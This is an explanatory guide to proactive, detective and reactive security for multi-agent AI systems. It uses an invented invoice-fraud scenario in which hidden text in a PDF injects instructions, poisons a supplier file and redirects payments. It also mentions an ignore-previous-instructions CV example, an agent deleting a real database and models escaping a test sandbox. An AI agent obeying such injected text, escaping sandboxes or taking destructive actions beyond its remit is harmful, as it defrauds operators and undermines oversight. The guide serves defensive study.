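# Proactive, reactive and detective security measures for multi-agent AI systems

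## What is a multi-agent AI system, and how can it be attacked?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model decides what to do next and acts through tools, such as an email account or a payment system. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that pass messages, tasks or data to one another. Companies use such systems for work with many steps, like handling a supplier's invoice from the first email to the bank transfer. Proactive security measures stop a harmful action before it happens, detective measures reveal it, and reactive measures limit or repair the harm.

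### The parts of an agent

For security purposes an agent has four parts: a model, tools, memory and credentials.

The model is usually a large language model, a program that continues a text one small piece (a token) at a time. Ordinary code around the model runs a loop. The code combines the operator's instructions, the task, a description of each tool and whatever seems relevant from memory into one text, the prompt, which the model continues. If the model's continuation requests a tool, such as a lookup of supplier 4471, the code runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of another request.

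A tool is any function, program or service that the agent can call. *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), divides memory into short-term memory, which lasts for one session, and long-term memory, which persists across sessions. Credentials are the keys and tokens an agent uses to log in to other systems. Agents often log in through machine accounts, and OWASP warns that these may lack the oversight that comes with a human user's session.

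An agent's tools and credentials limit the damage an attack can do. For example, a model that writes "transfer €40,000" can move money only if it has a payment tool and a valid key.

### What changes with several agents

OWASP describes a multi-agent architecture as a single-agent architecture plus messages between agents and, optionally, a coordinator. The coordinator, or orchestrator, is an agent or a plain program that assigns tasks to the agents. It may follow a fixed script, or a model may choose at each step which agent does what. Some agents can also create sub-agents, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts note in joint guidance.

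Agents in a multi-agent system can delegate, so one agent's output becomes another agent's task. They may also share a memory, so one agent can store a mistake that another later relies on.

Two open standards carry much of the traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to its tools. When the project behind it released the current specification in July 2026, it counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In that version, each request is self-contained and includes the name of the program that sent it. The tool's name is in a header, so a gateway can check it without opening the message. The sender fills in its own name, so this doesn't prove its identity. Proof of identity depends on separate authorisation steps, which the same release tightened.

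Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard for connecting agents to other agents. An agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and delegate work to it. Google launched the standard in April 2025. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), the first stable version followed in March 2026 and added signed cards, which let an agent verify cryptographically whose card it is reading.

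The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* uses a car repair shop as an example. A mechanic agent uses MCP to read error codes from a diagnostic scanner, and A2A to ask a parts supplier's agent whether a part is in stock. The scanner takes a structured input and returns a structured output, while the supplier's agent may ask questions back, negotiate, or keep a task open for a long time. The mechanic agent often can't see the reasoning behind the supplier's messages. Even if a signature can establish who sent a message, the sender may have been fooled.

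### A company's invoice agents

Suppose a company pays its suppliers with four agents.

| Agent | What it reads | What it can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orchestrator | Reports from the other agents | Assign tasks |
| Reader agent | Supplier emails and attached invoices | Report what an invoice contains |
| Records agent | Tasks from the orchestrator, the supplier file | Change supplier details, including bank accounts |
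| Payment agent | Tasks from the orchestrator, the supplier file | Send money |

Similar products exist. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes an agent that watches a mailbox for PDF invoices, extracts the data, matches each invoice to a vendor and drafts purchase documents for a person to review. The invented company has removed the human reviewer. Its use of agents also goes beyond what the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise, which is to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

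An attack on the company could run as follows.

1. A fraudster emails an invoice in the name of Dalby Paper, a supplier that the company really uses. The visible page looks ordinary. White type on the white background adds that Dalby has changed banks, that the finance department has confirmed the change, and that whoever processes the invoice must report the new account as a verified update.
2. The reader agent extracts the text of the PDF. Colour does not survive extraction, so the hidden lines land in the prompt next to the amount and the due date. The agent reports an invoice for €18,400 and a verified change of bank account.
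3. The orchestrator sends changes of supplier details to the records agent, as always. The records agent stores the new account.
4. The orchestrator tells the payment agent to pay Dalby Paper. The payment agent looks up the account in the supplier file and sends €18,400 to the fraudster.

The fraudster did not need a password or a flaw in the company's code. A month later, the real Dalby Paper sends an invoice, and the payment agent pays that one to the fraudster too.

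This kind of fraud is older than AI. Accounts clerks have been getting emails about "new bank details" for years. OWASP includes an intermediate version, in which hidden instructions make an AI office assistant swap a vendor's bank details, and an employee who trusts the assistant wires the money. A suspicious employee could still stop this version by phoning the vendor.

### What went wrong, in the field's terms

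Step 2 is a prompt injection, which is text placed where an agent will read it and written so that the agent takes it as an instruction. It is indirect because the attacker had no access to the agent and only wrote something that the agent later processed. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an essay by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply.

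Google searched for injections in successive snapshots of Common Crawl, an archive that captures two to three billion web pages a month. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but most of the injections found were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or experiments, and few were sophisticated. The archive leaves out most social media and all private email, so the results are weak evidence of how often attackers target a reader agent's inbox.

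Payment fraud has since appeared. *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money* (Paganini, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had documented two active campaigns that hid instructions in web pages to make agents pay or trust fake sites. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) mentions financial losses, but this is only weak evidence that the campaigns collected money.

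Attackers can reach agents through more than emails and web pages. Blue41 showed that text in the description field of a bank transfer could steer a European bank's AI assistant, and lists merchant data, support messages and customer notes as other places where this could happen. If the invoice company let its payment agent read incoming bank statements, anyone could send text to that agent by transferring one cent to the company.

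Step 3 is memory poisoning, which means planting false or hostile content in what an agent stores and later relies on. The supplier file is a business record, but it works as agent memory because agents write to it and other agents act on it. OWASP describes a similar attack, in which an attacker corrupts the refund policy in a customer service system's shared memory and every agent that consults the policy gives wrong refunds. Poisoned memory outlasts the message that carried it, so deleting the fraudulent email after step 3 would not correct the supplier file.

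The records agent was also a confused deputy, a privileged program tricked into acting for someone who lacks its privileges. The fraudster could not edit the supplier file, but the records agent could. In a multi-agent system, the trick can work through another agent. The records agent never saw the fraudster's text, only a task from the orchestrator. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a procurement agent that has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and whose outputs other agents come to rely on. In the directorate's example, an attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and can then modify contracts and approve payments.

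This sequence is a cascading failure, in which a fault in one component spreads because the next component accepts its output and builds on it. Cascading failures can also happen without an attacker. If the reader agent had misread a digit of a genuine new account number, the records agent would have stored the error and the payment agent would have paid a stranger. OWASP gives the example of an agent that mistakes a suspicious transaction for a legitimate one, and other agents then confirm the mistake and act on it.

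After step 2, the reader is a compromised agent, meaning one that acts for an attacker or against its operator's policy, whatever the cause. By that definition, the records agent and the payment agent also become compromised, although both followed their own instructions exactly.

### Why ordinary software is easier to defend

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the surname to the database separately from the command, so that the database never executes it. David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because they receive instructions and data as a single run of tokens and predict the next one. Developers can make an attack harder by marking untrusted text or training the model to give it less weight, but neither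 measure guarantees that the model won't follow instructions in that text. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

The Australian Signals Directorate notes that agents can also take different actions in response to identical prompts, partly because models choose their words with some randomness and partly because the surrounding context changes. This variation helps attackers more than defenders. If a hidden instruction works on 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, there is about a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) that it will fail in all ten of a security team's test runs, and the team may well conclude that the agent is safe. A fraudster who sends twenty invoices containing the instruction has a 64% chance that at least one will work.

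The fraud is also hard to detect from the logs. The records agent's log for that day contains a valid login, a task from the orchestrator and an edit the agent was authorised to make. The payment agent's log contains a payment to the account on file. Each entry is accurate. A stolen password might have left a login from an unusual place, but here a trusted agent did its usual job at the usual hour. The Australian Signals Directorate says the same of its procurement agent, whose legitimate-looking audit logs delay detection. It adds that when several agents share a decision, such as approving a payment, each agent's log holds only part of the record, so investigators struggle to establish which agent caused the error.

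### Threats specific to multi-agent systems

OWASP's guide lists seventeen threats, most of which can affect a single agent. It categorizes three under multi-agent systems and addresses all three in one of its playbooks.

- Agent communication poisoning: an attacker manipulates the messages between agents in order to spread false information or misdirect decisions. The false "verified change" in the reader's report arguably counts, although nobody tampered with the channel itself.
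- Human attacks on multi-agent systems: a person exploits delegation and trust between agents, for example by pushing a request back and forth until one agent grants it on the assumption that another has already checked it.
- Rogue agents: a malicious or compromised agent operates inside the system but outside normal monitoring. In one of OWASP's scenarios it impersonates the agent that approves payments and slips in fraudulent transactions.

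FinBot, a simulated vendor and invoice platform run by several agents, is a live system that anyone can practise on. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *FinBot CTF Is Live* (2026) describes how hostile data from one vendor can reach the administrators' agents and other customers' accounts through shared context.

Real cases are harder to find. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists named incidents for several of its ten risks, including an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini, but none for forged messages between agents or for cascading failures. Its example of a rogue agent, a coding assistant at the software company Replit that deleted a real database, was working alone. The better evidence so far for attacks that spread from one agent to the next comes from experiments.

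## What do proactive, reactive and detective mean in a security playbook?

A security playbook is a written set of steps that a team follows against one class of threat. OWASP's guide has six playbooks for AI agents, and each consists of a proactive, a reactive and a detective step. OWASP defines these terms only as prevention, response and monitoring. The three-way split is a version of a much older one from accounting.

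### From auditing to information security

Auditors use the word "control" for any measure that reduces the risk of error or fraud. If a small firm's bank requires two signatures on large cheques, that is a preventive control, because a dishonest clerk can't send the money alone. Comparing the bank statement with the firm's own books every month is a detective control, because it can reveal a false payment only after it has happened. Recalling the payment and correcting the books is a corrective control.

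The difference matters to an auditor because one kind of control can compensate when another fails. If the second signatory routinely signs whatever arrives, the monthly comparison may still catch a false payment, but only after the money has left.

The distinction between preventive and detective controls carried over when companies moved their books onto computers. *Computer Controls and Audit* (1972), a manual from the accounting firm Touche Ross, has a section on it. Auditors also wrote about controls that deter or correct errors.

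Information security now uses the same vocabulary. The current edition of ISO/IEC 27002, an international catalogue of security controls, is *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (ISO/IEC, 2022). It introduced a set of tags for every control, including a control type, which can be preventive, detective or corrective. It defines a preventive control as one meant to keep an incident from occurring, a detective control as one that acts when the incident occurs, and a corrective control as one that acts afterward.

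These definitions rest mostly on timing, but what a control does is a better guide to its category. The comparison with the bank statement takes place weeks after the fraud, so a strict reading would class it as corrective even though it corrects nothing.

A measure's label describes its purpose and is not evidence that the measure works. For example, ISO/IEC tags the first entry in its catalogue, on written security policies, as "preventive". But according to the catalogue's introduction, a policy can only maintain risk, while compliance with the policy can modify it. Similarly, an instruction in an agent's prompt, such as "never change bank details because of an email", prevents something only if the model follows it.

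### OWASP's six playbooks

OWASP keeps three kinds of measure but replaces "corrective" with "reactive". "Reactive" is a little broader, since cutting off an agent's access is a reaction even if it doesn't correct anything. The table gives one measure from each step, under OWASP's label.

| Playbook | Threats | Proactive step | Reactive step | Detective step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Agent reasoning | Manipulated goals, deceptive behaviour, untraceable actions | Restrict the agent's tools | Detect and block unintended changes of behaviour | Keep logs that nobody can alter |
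| 2. Memory | Memory poisoning, false information that builds on itself | Check content before storing it | Restore memory to an earlier, validated state | Track where stored knowledge came from |
| 3. Tools and supply chain | Tool misuse, excess privileges, unexpected code execution, overload, protocol abuse, compromised components | Run tools in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from other systems | Require a user's approval for financial, medical and administrative tool calls | Suspend processes that use too many resources |
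| 4. Identity and privileges | Excess privileges, impersonation, protocol abuse | Issue credentials that soon expire | Let temporary extra permissions expire | Flag privileged actions outside an agent's normal scope |
| 5. Human oversight | Overwhelmed reviewers, manipulation of users | Automate low-risk approvals and keep people for high-impact ones | Track how often an agent tries to change its goals | Log cases in which people overrule the AI |
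| 6. Multi-agent communication | Communication poisoning, human attacks on multi-agent systems, rogue agents | Authenticate and encrypt messages between agents | Isolate rogue agents | Flag actions that one agent refused and another later approved |

A team finds the playbooks it needs by answering six questions about its system: whether the agent decides its own steps, relies on stored memory, or acts through tools, and whether the system depends on authentication, needs people to work, or contains several interacting agents. Each "yes" leads to a group of threats and a playbook.

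The invoice company from the previous section would answer "yes" to every question except the fifth, because it removed its human reviewer. It would then skip playbook 5, which recommends human oversight for high-impact tasks. The questions direct a team to the threats its current design faces, so the team can miss a safeguard that the design lacks.

### What version 1.1 added

OWASP published the original guide on 17 February 2025. It listed fifteen threats, according to the *Changelog* (2026) of a separate threat-modelling playbook derived from OWASP's work. Version 1.1, from December 2025, added two more.

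One addition is abuse of protocols such as MCP and A2A. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker puts a misleading tool description in a registry that several agents share. An agent relies on the description, calls the tool and leaks sensitive data.

The other addition is supply chain compromise, in which the attacker tampers with a component before it reaches the user. OWASP's example is Amazon's coding agent Q. An attacker inserted into the agent's code repository an instruction to wipe the user's system, and Amazon unknowingly published it in an update that reached thousands of developers. The instruction failed to run as intended.

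OWASP's overview assigns protocol abuse to playbooks 3 and 4, not to playbook 6 on multi-agent communication, so a team that goes straight to playbook 6 will miss relevant advice. For example, playbook 3 recommends sandboxing tool calls that arrive through A2A or MCP in particular, because they may bypass the point where a user would normally give consent. Playbooks 3 and 4 each open with a list of the threats they mitigate, but neither list includes protocol abuse.

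The guide has several other inconsistencies. OWASP announces five playbooks but gives six. It matches playbook 6 to the fifth question about the system, although the multi-agent threats belong to the sixth. In a passage on supply chains, OWASP says it has introduced no new threat there, but a table a few pages later lists one. These are probably leftovers from earlier drafts, and a careful reader can work around them.

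### Where OWASP's labels don't fit

A bigger problem is that some individual measures are mislabeled. Playbook 3 treats a user's approval of a financial tool call as reactive, but the approval comes before the payment and can prevent it. The same playbook puts automatic suspension in the detective step, although suspending a process is a response. Playbook 2 lists anomaly detection in memory logs as a reactive measure, but it is detective.

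These are not isolated slips. The six reactive steps contain 28 entries between them. Going by what each entry does:

- 15 reveal something, by logging, tracking, re-checking or flagging it.
- 6 prevent something, for example by requiring approval or limiting how long an agent keeps extra permissions.
- 5 limit or repair harm. They are restoring memory, keeping the snapshots needed for that, and isolating, demoting or disabling a rogue agent.
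- 2 are the same check, which appears in playbooks 1 and 5 and both detects and blocks changes in an agent's behaviour.

Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, re-validating a suspect memory entry could count as part of a response. But you could not reasonably classify most of the 28 as reactive, and the steps labelled reactive in playbooks 3 and 4 include no response.

OWASP includes detection in some of its reactive steps, such as "Detect & Respond to Memory Poisoning" and "Detect & Block Rogue Agents". This may be partly because it puts the reactive step before the detective one, and a team can't respond to something it hasn't noticed.

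Copying may be another cause. Both reactive measures in playbook 5 also appear word for word in playbook 1. They concern changes in an agent's behaviour and goals, so neither helps a team whose reviewers are overwhelmed by approval requests, which is one of the two threats playbook 5 addresses.

Playbook 6 is the most consistent. Three of its five reactive measures are real responses, and its detective step consists entirely of monitoring.

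OWASP's own experts don't apply the labels uniformly either. In *Agentic Security* (2026), Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's initiative on agents, sorts mitigations under only two headings, "prevent" and "detect". Rate limits and the separation of agents from one another come under "detect", although both restrict what an attacker can do. Message signing also comes under "detect", whereas playbook 6 classes message authentication as proactive. Both choices make sense, since a signature lets the receiving agent reject a forged message and also reveals the attempt.

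The labels matter when a team uses them to divide up the work, even if it eventually carries out every measure. Suppose the invoice company completes all the proactive steps before launch and leaves the reactive ones for the following quarter. It would launch a payment agent without human approval of payments, because that measure is in a reactive step.

Labels also help teams look for gaps, which wrong labels hide. The derived playbook whose *Changelog* records OWASP's fifteen original threats uses the labels "preventive", "detective", "corrective" and "deterrent". It requires at least one preventive and one detective measure for every critical threat, and flags any that are missing. If the invoice company ran a similar check with OWASP's labels, it could mark "reactive" as covered for tool misuse because it had user approvals and log files, yet still have no way to stop a payment agent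 that had already begun to send money to a fraudster.

### A rule for sorting measures

A simple rule avoids most of these problems. It looks at what a measure does in relation to the harmful action.

- A proactive measure acts before the harmful action and stops it or makes it less likely.
- A detective measure reveals that the harmful action is happening or has happened.
- A reactive measure acts on that knowledge to limit or repair the harm.

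Applied to OWASP's lists, the rule moves a good many entries.

| Measure | OWASP's label | What the measure does | Label under the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring whether an agent's behaviour fits its role (playbook 1) | Proactive | Shows that an agent has left its role | Detective |
| Anomaly detection in memory logs (playbook 2) | Reactive | Shows unexpected updates | Detective |
| Limits on the use of unverified knowledge (playbook 2) | Detective | Keeps an agent from acting on it | Proactive |
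| User approval of financial tool calls (playbook 3) | Reactive | Holds the call until a person agrees | Proactive |
| Automatic suspension above a resource limit (playbook 3) | Detective | Stops a process that is already using too much | Reactive |
| Confirmation of authentication changes by two agents or a person (playbook 4) | Reactive | Holds the change until others agree | Proactive |
| Isolation of agents with suspicious protocol traffic (playbook 4) | Detective | Cuts off an agent after a warning sign | Reactive |

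The rule works only if everyone has the same harmful action in mind. The invoice fraud involved two harmful actions, the false change of account and the payment. Suppose an employee had spotted the false account before the payment and frozen all payments to Dalby Paper. Under the rule, the freeze is reactive because the employee acted on knowledge of harm that had already occurred, even though the freeze would have prevented a worse loss.

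A filter that finds hidden text in an invoice and discards it is proactive, even though it detects something, because it acts before any agent has done anything harmful. If it also alerts the security team, the alert is detective.

Measures that people prepare before an attack also cause confusion. In everyday English, "proactive" describes anything that people do in good time, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use the word this way. They call for "proactive measures" and then recommend monitoring, rollback and incident response plans, among other measures. Under the rule, a daily copy of the supplier file is reactive because, although somebody has to make it before an attack, it does nothing about the harm until somebody restores it.

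### One gateway with three functions

Some mechanisms fit all three labels. One example is a tool gateway, a program that every call from an agent to a tool must pass through. The invoice company could use one in the following ways.

1. The records agent asks to change Dalby Paper's bank account. The gateway holds the request until an employee has phoned Dalby on a number from an old contract. This is proactive.
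2. The gateway records every call. It alerts the security team when the payment agent is about to pay, or has just paid, an account that changed within the past month. For the false entry in the supplier file, this is detective.
3. The security team confirms the fraud and enters a new rule, and the gateway refuses all further calls from the records agent and all payments to the false account. This is reactive.

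The labels describe functions, and a product can have several functions, so the gateway doesn't need a single label. ISO/IEC's format allows this, since the table for each control can hold more than one value per tag.

A company that buys one product for all three functions loses prevention, detection and response at once if an administrator configures the gateway badly or gives the payment agent a key that works directly with the bank. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends several overlapping layers of controls for this reason, and it also warns that tools may operate outside the boundary that a monitoring system covers. A gap check should therefore count how many separate mechanisms provide the three functions, as well as whether each function is covered, because protection is weaker when all three depend on the same program.

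### Other ways to arrange the same measures

The three labels describe only what a measure does about an attack. Other frameworks also cover matters such as who decides how much risk to accept and whether anyone has a list of the agents.

The most widely used alternative is probably the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Version 2.0 has six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft for NIST, applies them to AI.

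Protect and Detect correspond roughly to proactive and detective measures. Respond and Recover split the reactive measures in two, which is useful because different people often do each job. Freezing the payment agent is a response and takes a minute. Recovery means correcting the supplier file, paying the real Dalby Paper and deciding when the agents can safely run again, which may take weeks. OWASP's playbooks hardly cover recovery beyond rolling back memory.

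Govern and Identify have no counterpart among the three labels. At the invoice company, Govern would cover the decision to remove the human reviewer, including who had the authority to make it. Identify would cover an inventory of which agents can write to the supplier file. Neither function stops fraud directly, but without them the company may not know where it needs safeguards. Megas and colleagues' tables for these two functions fill about 35 pages of the draft, compared with about 14 for Respond and Recover.

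In October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It arranges ten voluntary practices in five stages: Prepare, Detect, Respond, Recover and Report. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but say the practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents.

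The new stage here is Report, which covers telling affected parties, the government and the public. A team under pressure might forget to do this if it weren't a separate stage. Prepare covers all the work that has to be finished before an incident, whatever its purpose. It includes limiting an agent's access, setting up a monitored gateway for network traffic, and building the mechanisms for shutting an agent down, since a company can't wait until it needs those mechanisms to start building them.

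The practices cover agents that break their operator's rules without anyone telling them to. The agencies count an action caused by a prompt injection as instructed, so the invoice fraud is a different kind of incident. The stages still work for the fraud, as the next table shows.

| Measure at the invoice company | Rule | Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | October 2026 practices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
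| Decide who may remove a human check | No label | Govern | Prepare |
| List the agents that can edit the supplier file | No label | Identify | Prepare |
| Phone the supplier before changing its account | Proactive | Protect | Prepare |
| Flag payments to recently changed accounts | Detective | Detect | Detect |
| Freeze the payment agent | Reactive | Respond | Respond |
| Restore the supplier file and restart the agents | Reactive | Recover | Recover |
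| Tell Dalby Paper and the bank | Reactive | Respond | Report |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners instead organise their joint guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, by the phases of a system's life: design, development, deployment and operation. They address the design advice mainly to developers, the development advice to developers and vendors, and the deployment and operation advice to vendors and operators.

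This order shows when a team has to do the work and who can do it. The guidance puts monitoring under operation, but logging, rollback and containment under development. A company that buys its agents can't easily add those three later. The invoice company's security team will have little to monitor if the vendor didn't build in logging of the messages between agents, so the team should ask about logs before the company signs the contract.

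The guidance also prioritises some kinds of measure over others, which OWASP's playbooks don't. Until security practices and standards mature, it advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. For the invoice company, this could mean holding payments to new accounts for two days, even if some suppliers complain. The advice implies that prevention will sometimes fail, which is hard to dispute because prompt injection still has no complete fix.

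None of these frameworks lists the specific security controls a multi-agent system needs. NIST plans to fill this gap with "overlays", which select and adapt controls from its general catalogue, SP 800-53, for a particular kind of system. NIST proposed a series of overlays for AI in an August 2025 concept paper, with multi-agent systems among the use cases.

Progress has been slow. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, after an executive order required US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". By then, the only overlay material NIST had released was the concept paper and an annotated outline from January, which covers predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify). The multi-agent overlay was still only a proposed use case. For now, a company with several agents has to choose its own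 controls from general catalogues and lists like OWASP's.

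## Which proactive measures limit what a single agent can do?

Because prompt injection has no complete fix, most proactive measures assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and limit what the agent can do when that happens. Ordinary software around the model, such as the login system or the tool gateway, enforces these limits. Filters are the main exception, because they try to recognise hostile text before the model acts on it. Human approval is a last check before an action that would be hard to undo.

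### Identity and short-lived credentials

If the invoice company's four agents share one key, an attacker who takes over the reader agent can edit the supplier file, because the file's software can't distinguish the reader from the records agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise developers to give each agent its own cryptographic identity. Each agent signs its requests with a private key that no other agent holds. The receiving system checks the signature against a registry of known agents and refuses any key that isn't listed.

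Giving each agent a separate identity stops one agent from posing as another. It would not have stopped the invoice fraud, because the records agent changed the account under its own name. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) states more generally that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but doesn't establish what the agent is allowed to do there.

A thief can use a stolen permanent key until somebody replaces it. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete. OWASP recommends "just-in-time" access, which grants a tool only when a task requires it and withdraws it straight afterwards. The payment agent could get a token that is valid for ten minutes and for one payment to one supplier, so a thief who found it in a log the next day couldn't use it.

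The drawback is that the system depends on another service to issue the tokens. If that service fails, no supplier gets paid, and an attacker who controls it can issue tokens at will. The service must also require more than an agent's claim before it issues a token. If the orchestrator can get a token just by stating that a payment is due, an attacker who fools the orchestrator can get one too.

### Least privilege, checked at every call

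Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. The simplest form is an allowlist, which names the tools an agent may call and blocks the rest.

It also matters when permissions are checked. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a company connects a scheduling component to its customer support agent and gives it broad access at start-up. An attacker later compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on the old permission decisions, so the attacker gets into account management, and then billing and refunds. The directorate recommends a central service that decides on each request as it arrives. This slows every call a little, but keeping the rules up to date is probably the larger burden.

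An allowlist often needs to permit individual functions rather than whole tools. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, built a team of agents that pays a small firm's suppliers, much like the invoice company's. The bank tool has four functions. The approval agent can call only the one that approves a payment, and the payment agent can call only the one that makes it, so neither can pay anyone alone. The agent that reads email can call only the inbox, so it can't send money even if an email tells it to.

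Alhindi enforced such limits with seL4, a small operating-system kernel with mathematically proved access controls (though the proofs don't cover the configuration tested). He tested it on 249 attack cases, three times each, from the banking and workplace chat tasks in AgentDojo. This benchmark gives an agent an ordinary task, plants an attacker's instruction in the data the agent's tools return, and checks whether the task and the attack succeed. The agent did what the attacker wanted in 48% of runs when it had access to every function, and in 7% when it had access only to the functions its task needed. The model could still see the forbidden functions and tried to call them 2,095 times, but the kernel blocked every call.

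In runs without an attack, the limits cut task completion from 68% to 58%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks the test could easily miss a real loss of that size.

The 7% is also a best case. Alhindi took each agent's permissions from the benchmark's own solution to the task, but a company has to set permissions before it knows exactly what the task will require, and will usually grant more. The model was GPT-4o mini, which is old and fairly easy to fool. In a harsher test, where a script took full control of the agent and made every call the attacker needed, the limits stopped 73% of the attacks.

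About half of the attacks that still worked against the fooled model used the function for sending money. The agent needed that function to pay a bill, and the attacker only had to change the recipient. A list of permitted functions can't prevent this because it doesn't restrict the arguments (the values an agent passes to a function).

Some systems therefore also check the arguments of tool calls. Progent, for example, runs a check outside the model that compares each call with a written policy. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that standard attacks succeeded against Progent 4.2% of the time, and attacks written to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. The paper cautions that its own attack was weak, so the low figure may not reflect a strong defence.

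The invoice company's payment tool could accept a supplier number but no account number, and reject any amount that differs from the purchase order. This would block a direct request to pay a stranger. It wouldn't have stopped the Dalby Paper fraud, because the false account was already in the supplier file. The records agent's tool arguments also need limits, especially the bank account field.

### Sandboxes and rate limits

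A sandbox matters most when an agent runs code or opens files from unknown sources. A malicious PDF might exploit a flaw in the software that reads it, then try to install malware or connect to the attacker's server. OWASP recommends running tools in isolated containers with limited memory and processor time and no access to the wider network or sensitive system resources. The system destroys or resets the container after each use, which removes anything the PDF installed before the agent opens the next file.

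Coding agents already work in something similar. According to *AgentSpy* (2026), their standard sandboxes let an agent write inside its workspace but restrict network access and writing elsewhere. The main drawback is maintenance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes permission checks in the company's coding agent, calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network breaks the isolation.

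Sandboxes also fail at those openings. Alhindi recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a flaw in the package proxy, the program that fetched software for them and was their only route out. The invoice fraud required no escape, because the false account was in the reader agent's report, which was supposed to leave the sandbox.

Rate limits cap how often an agent can do something. They stop runaway loops and attempts to overload a system, and they also reduce the number of tries an attacker gets. If the hidden instruction works on 5% of attempts, a fraudster who sends twenty invoices in a day has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A cap of three invoices per sender per day would cut that to 14%. But the fraudster can try again the next day or use several addresses, and honest suppliers who send a batch of invoices at the end of the month will have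 to wait.

### Signed definitions and a component inventory

An agent's behaviour depends on text that other people wrote, such as its prompt template and the descriptions of its tools. Someone who edits a tool description can change what the agent does without changing the agent's code. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that models are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and that attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to those of legitimate tools.

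OWASP recommends digital signatures for agent cards, prompt templates, and model and tool definitions. The publisher signs the file, and the agent's software checks the signature before loading it. The check fails if the file has changed at all since it was signed. The company also has to decide whose signatures to accept, for example with an approved list of tools and versions.

A signature doesn't show that the content is harmless. In the Amazon Q case, Amazon itself published the tampered update, so its signature would have been valid. OWASP advises putting prompts and memory definitions through peer review, like code. This is a better defence against that kind of attack, though it slows down every small change of wording.

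The inventory is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a program. SBOMs for AI also list an agent's components. If a PDF library is reported to be unsafe, the company can use the inventory to find out within minutes whether the reader agent uses that library, though the inventory doesn't block anything by itself.

### Checks before anything enters memory

Rejecting a false memory entry is easier than finding and removing it later. OWASP's second playbook recommends scanning new entries for anomalies, recording their sources, accepting lasting entries only from trusted sources, and checking new claims against trusted references before storing them. It also advises keeping users' sessions separate and deleting old material, which leaves less for an attacker to corrupt. OWASP doesn't report how well these measures work.

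Checking the source of a claim is probably more useful than checking its content. The records agent received a task to store a verified change of bank account for Dalby Paper. Suppliers do change banks, so a model asked to judge whether the task was plausible would likely approve it, and a second agent that read the same report probably would too. But the claim came from an email, and a rule against ever accepting account details from email would have blocked it.

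Such a rule works only if the record of the source remains intact as it passes from the reader through the orchestrator to the records agent. If the agents write that record themselves, the fraudster can use the text to instruct them what to write, and did so here by claiming in the hidden lines that the finance department had confirmed the change. Ordinary code therefore has to attach the source label and pass it along.

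### How CaMeL separates the plan from untrusted data

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", applies this idea to everything an agent does. Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, introduced it in 2025, building on an earlier design by the programmer Simon Willison. Willison explains CaMeL in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

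Willison's design uses two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. This prevents an attacker from changing the plan, but not the data used in it. For example, an attacker could make the quarantined model return the wrong email address, and the privileged model would then send a confidential document there. CaMeL extends this design by tracking where each value came from.

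Take the request "pay the latest invoice from Dalby Paper".

1. The privileged model sees the request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python: fetch the latest email, extract the amount and the account, send the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the email in a variable, and the privileged model never sees what is inside.
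3. Where the program needs the amount, the interpreter passes the email to the quarantined model, which has to answer in a format fixed in advance, such as a number.
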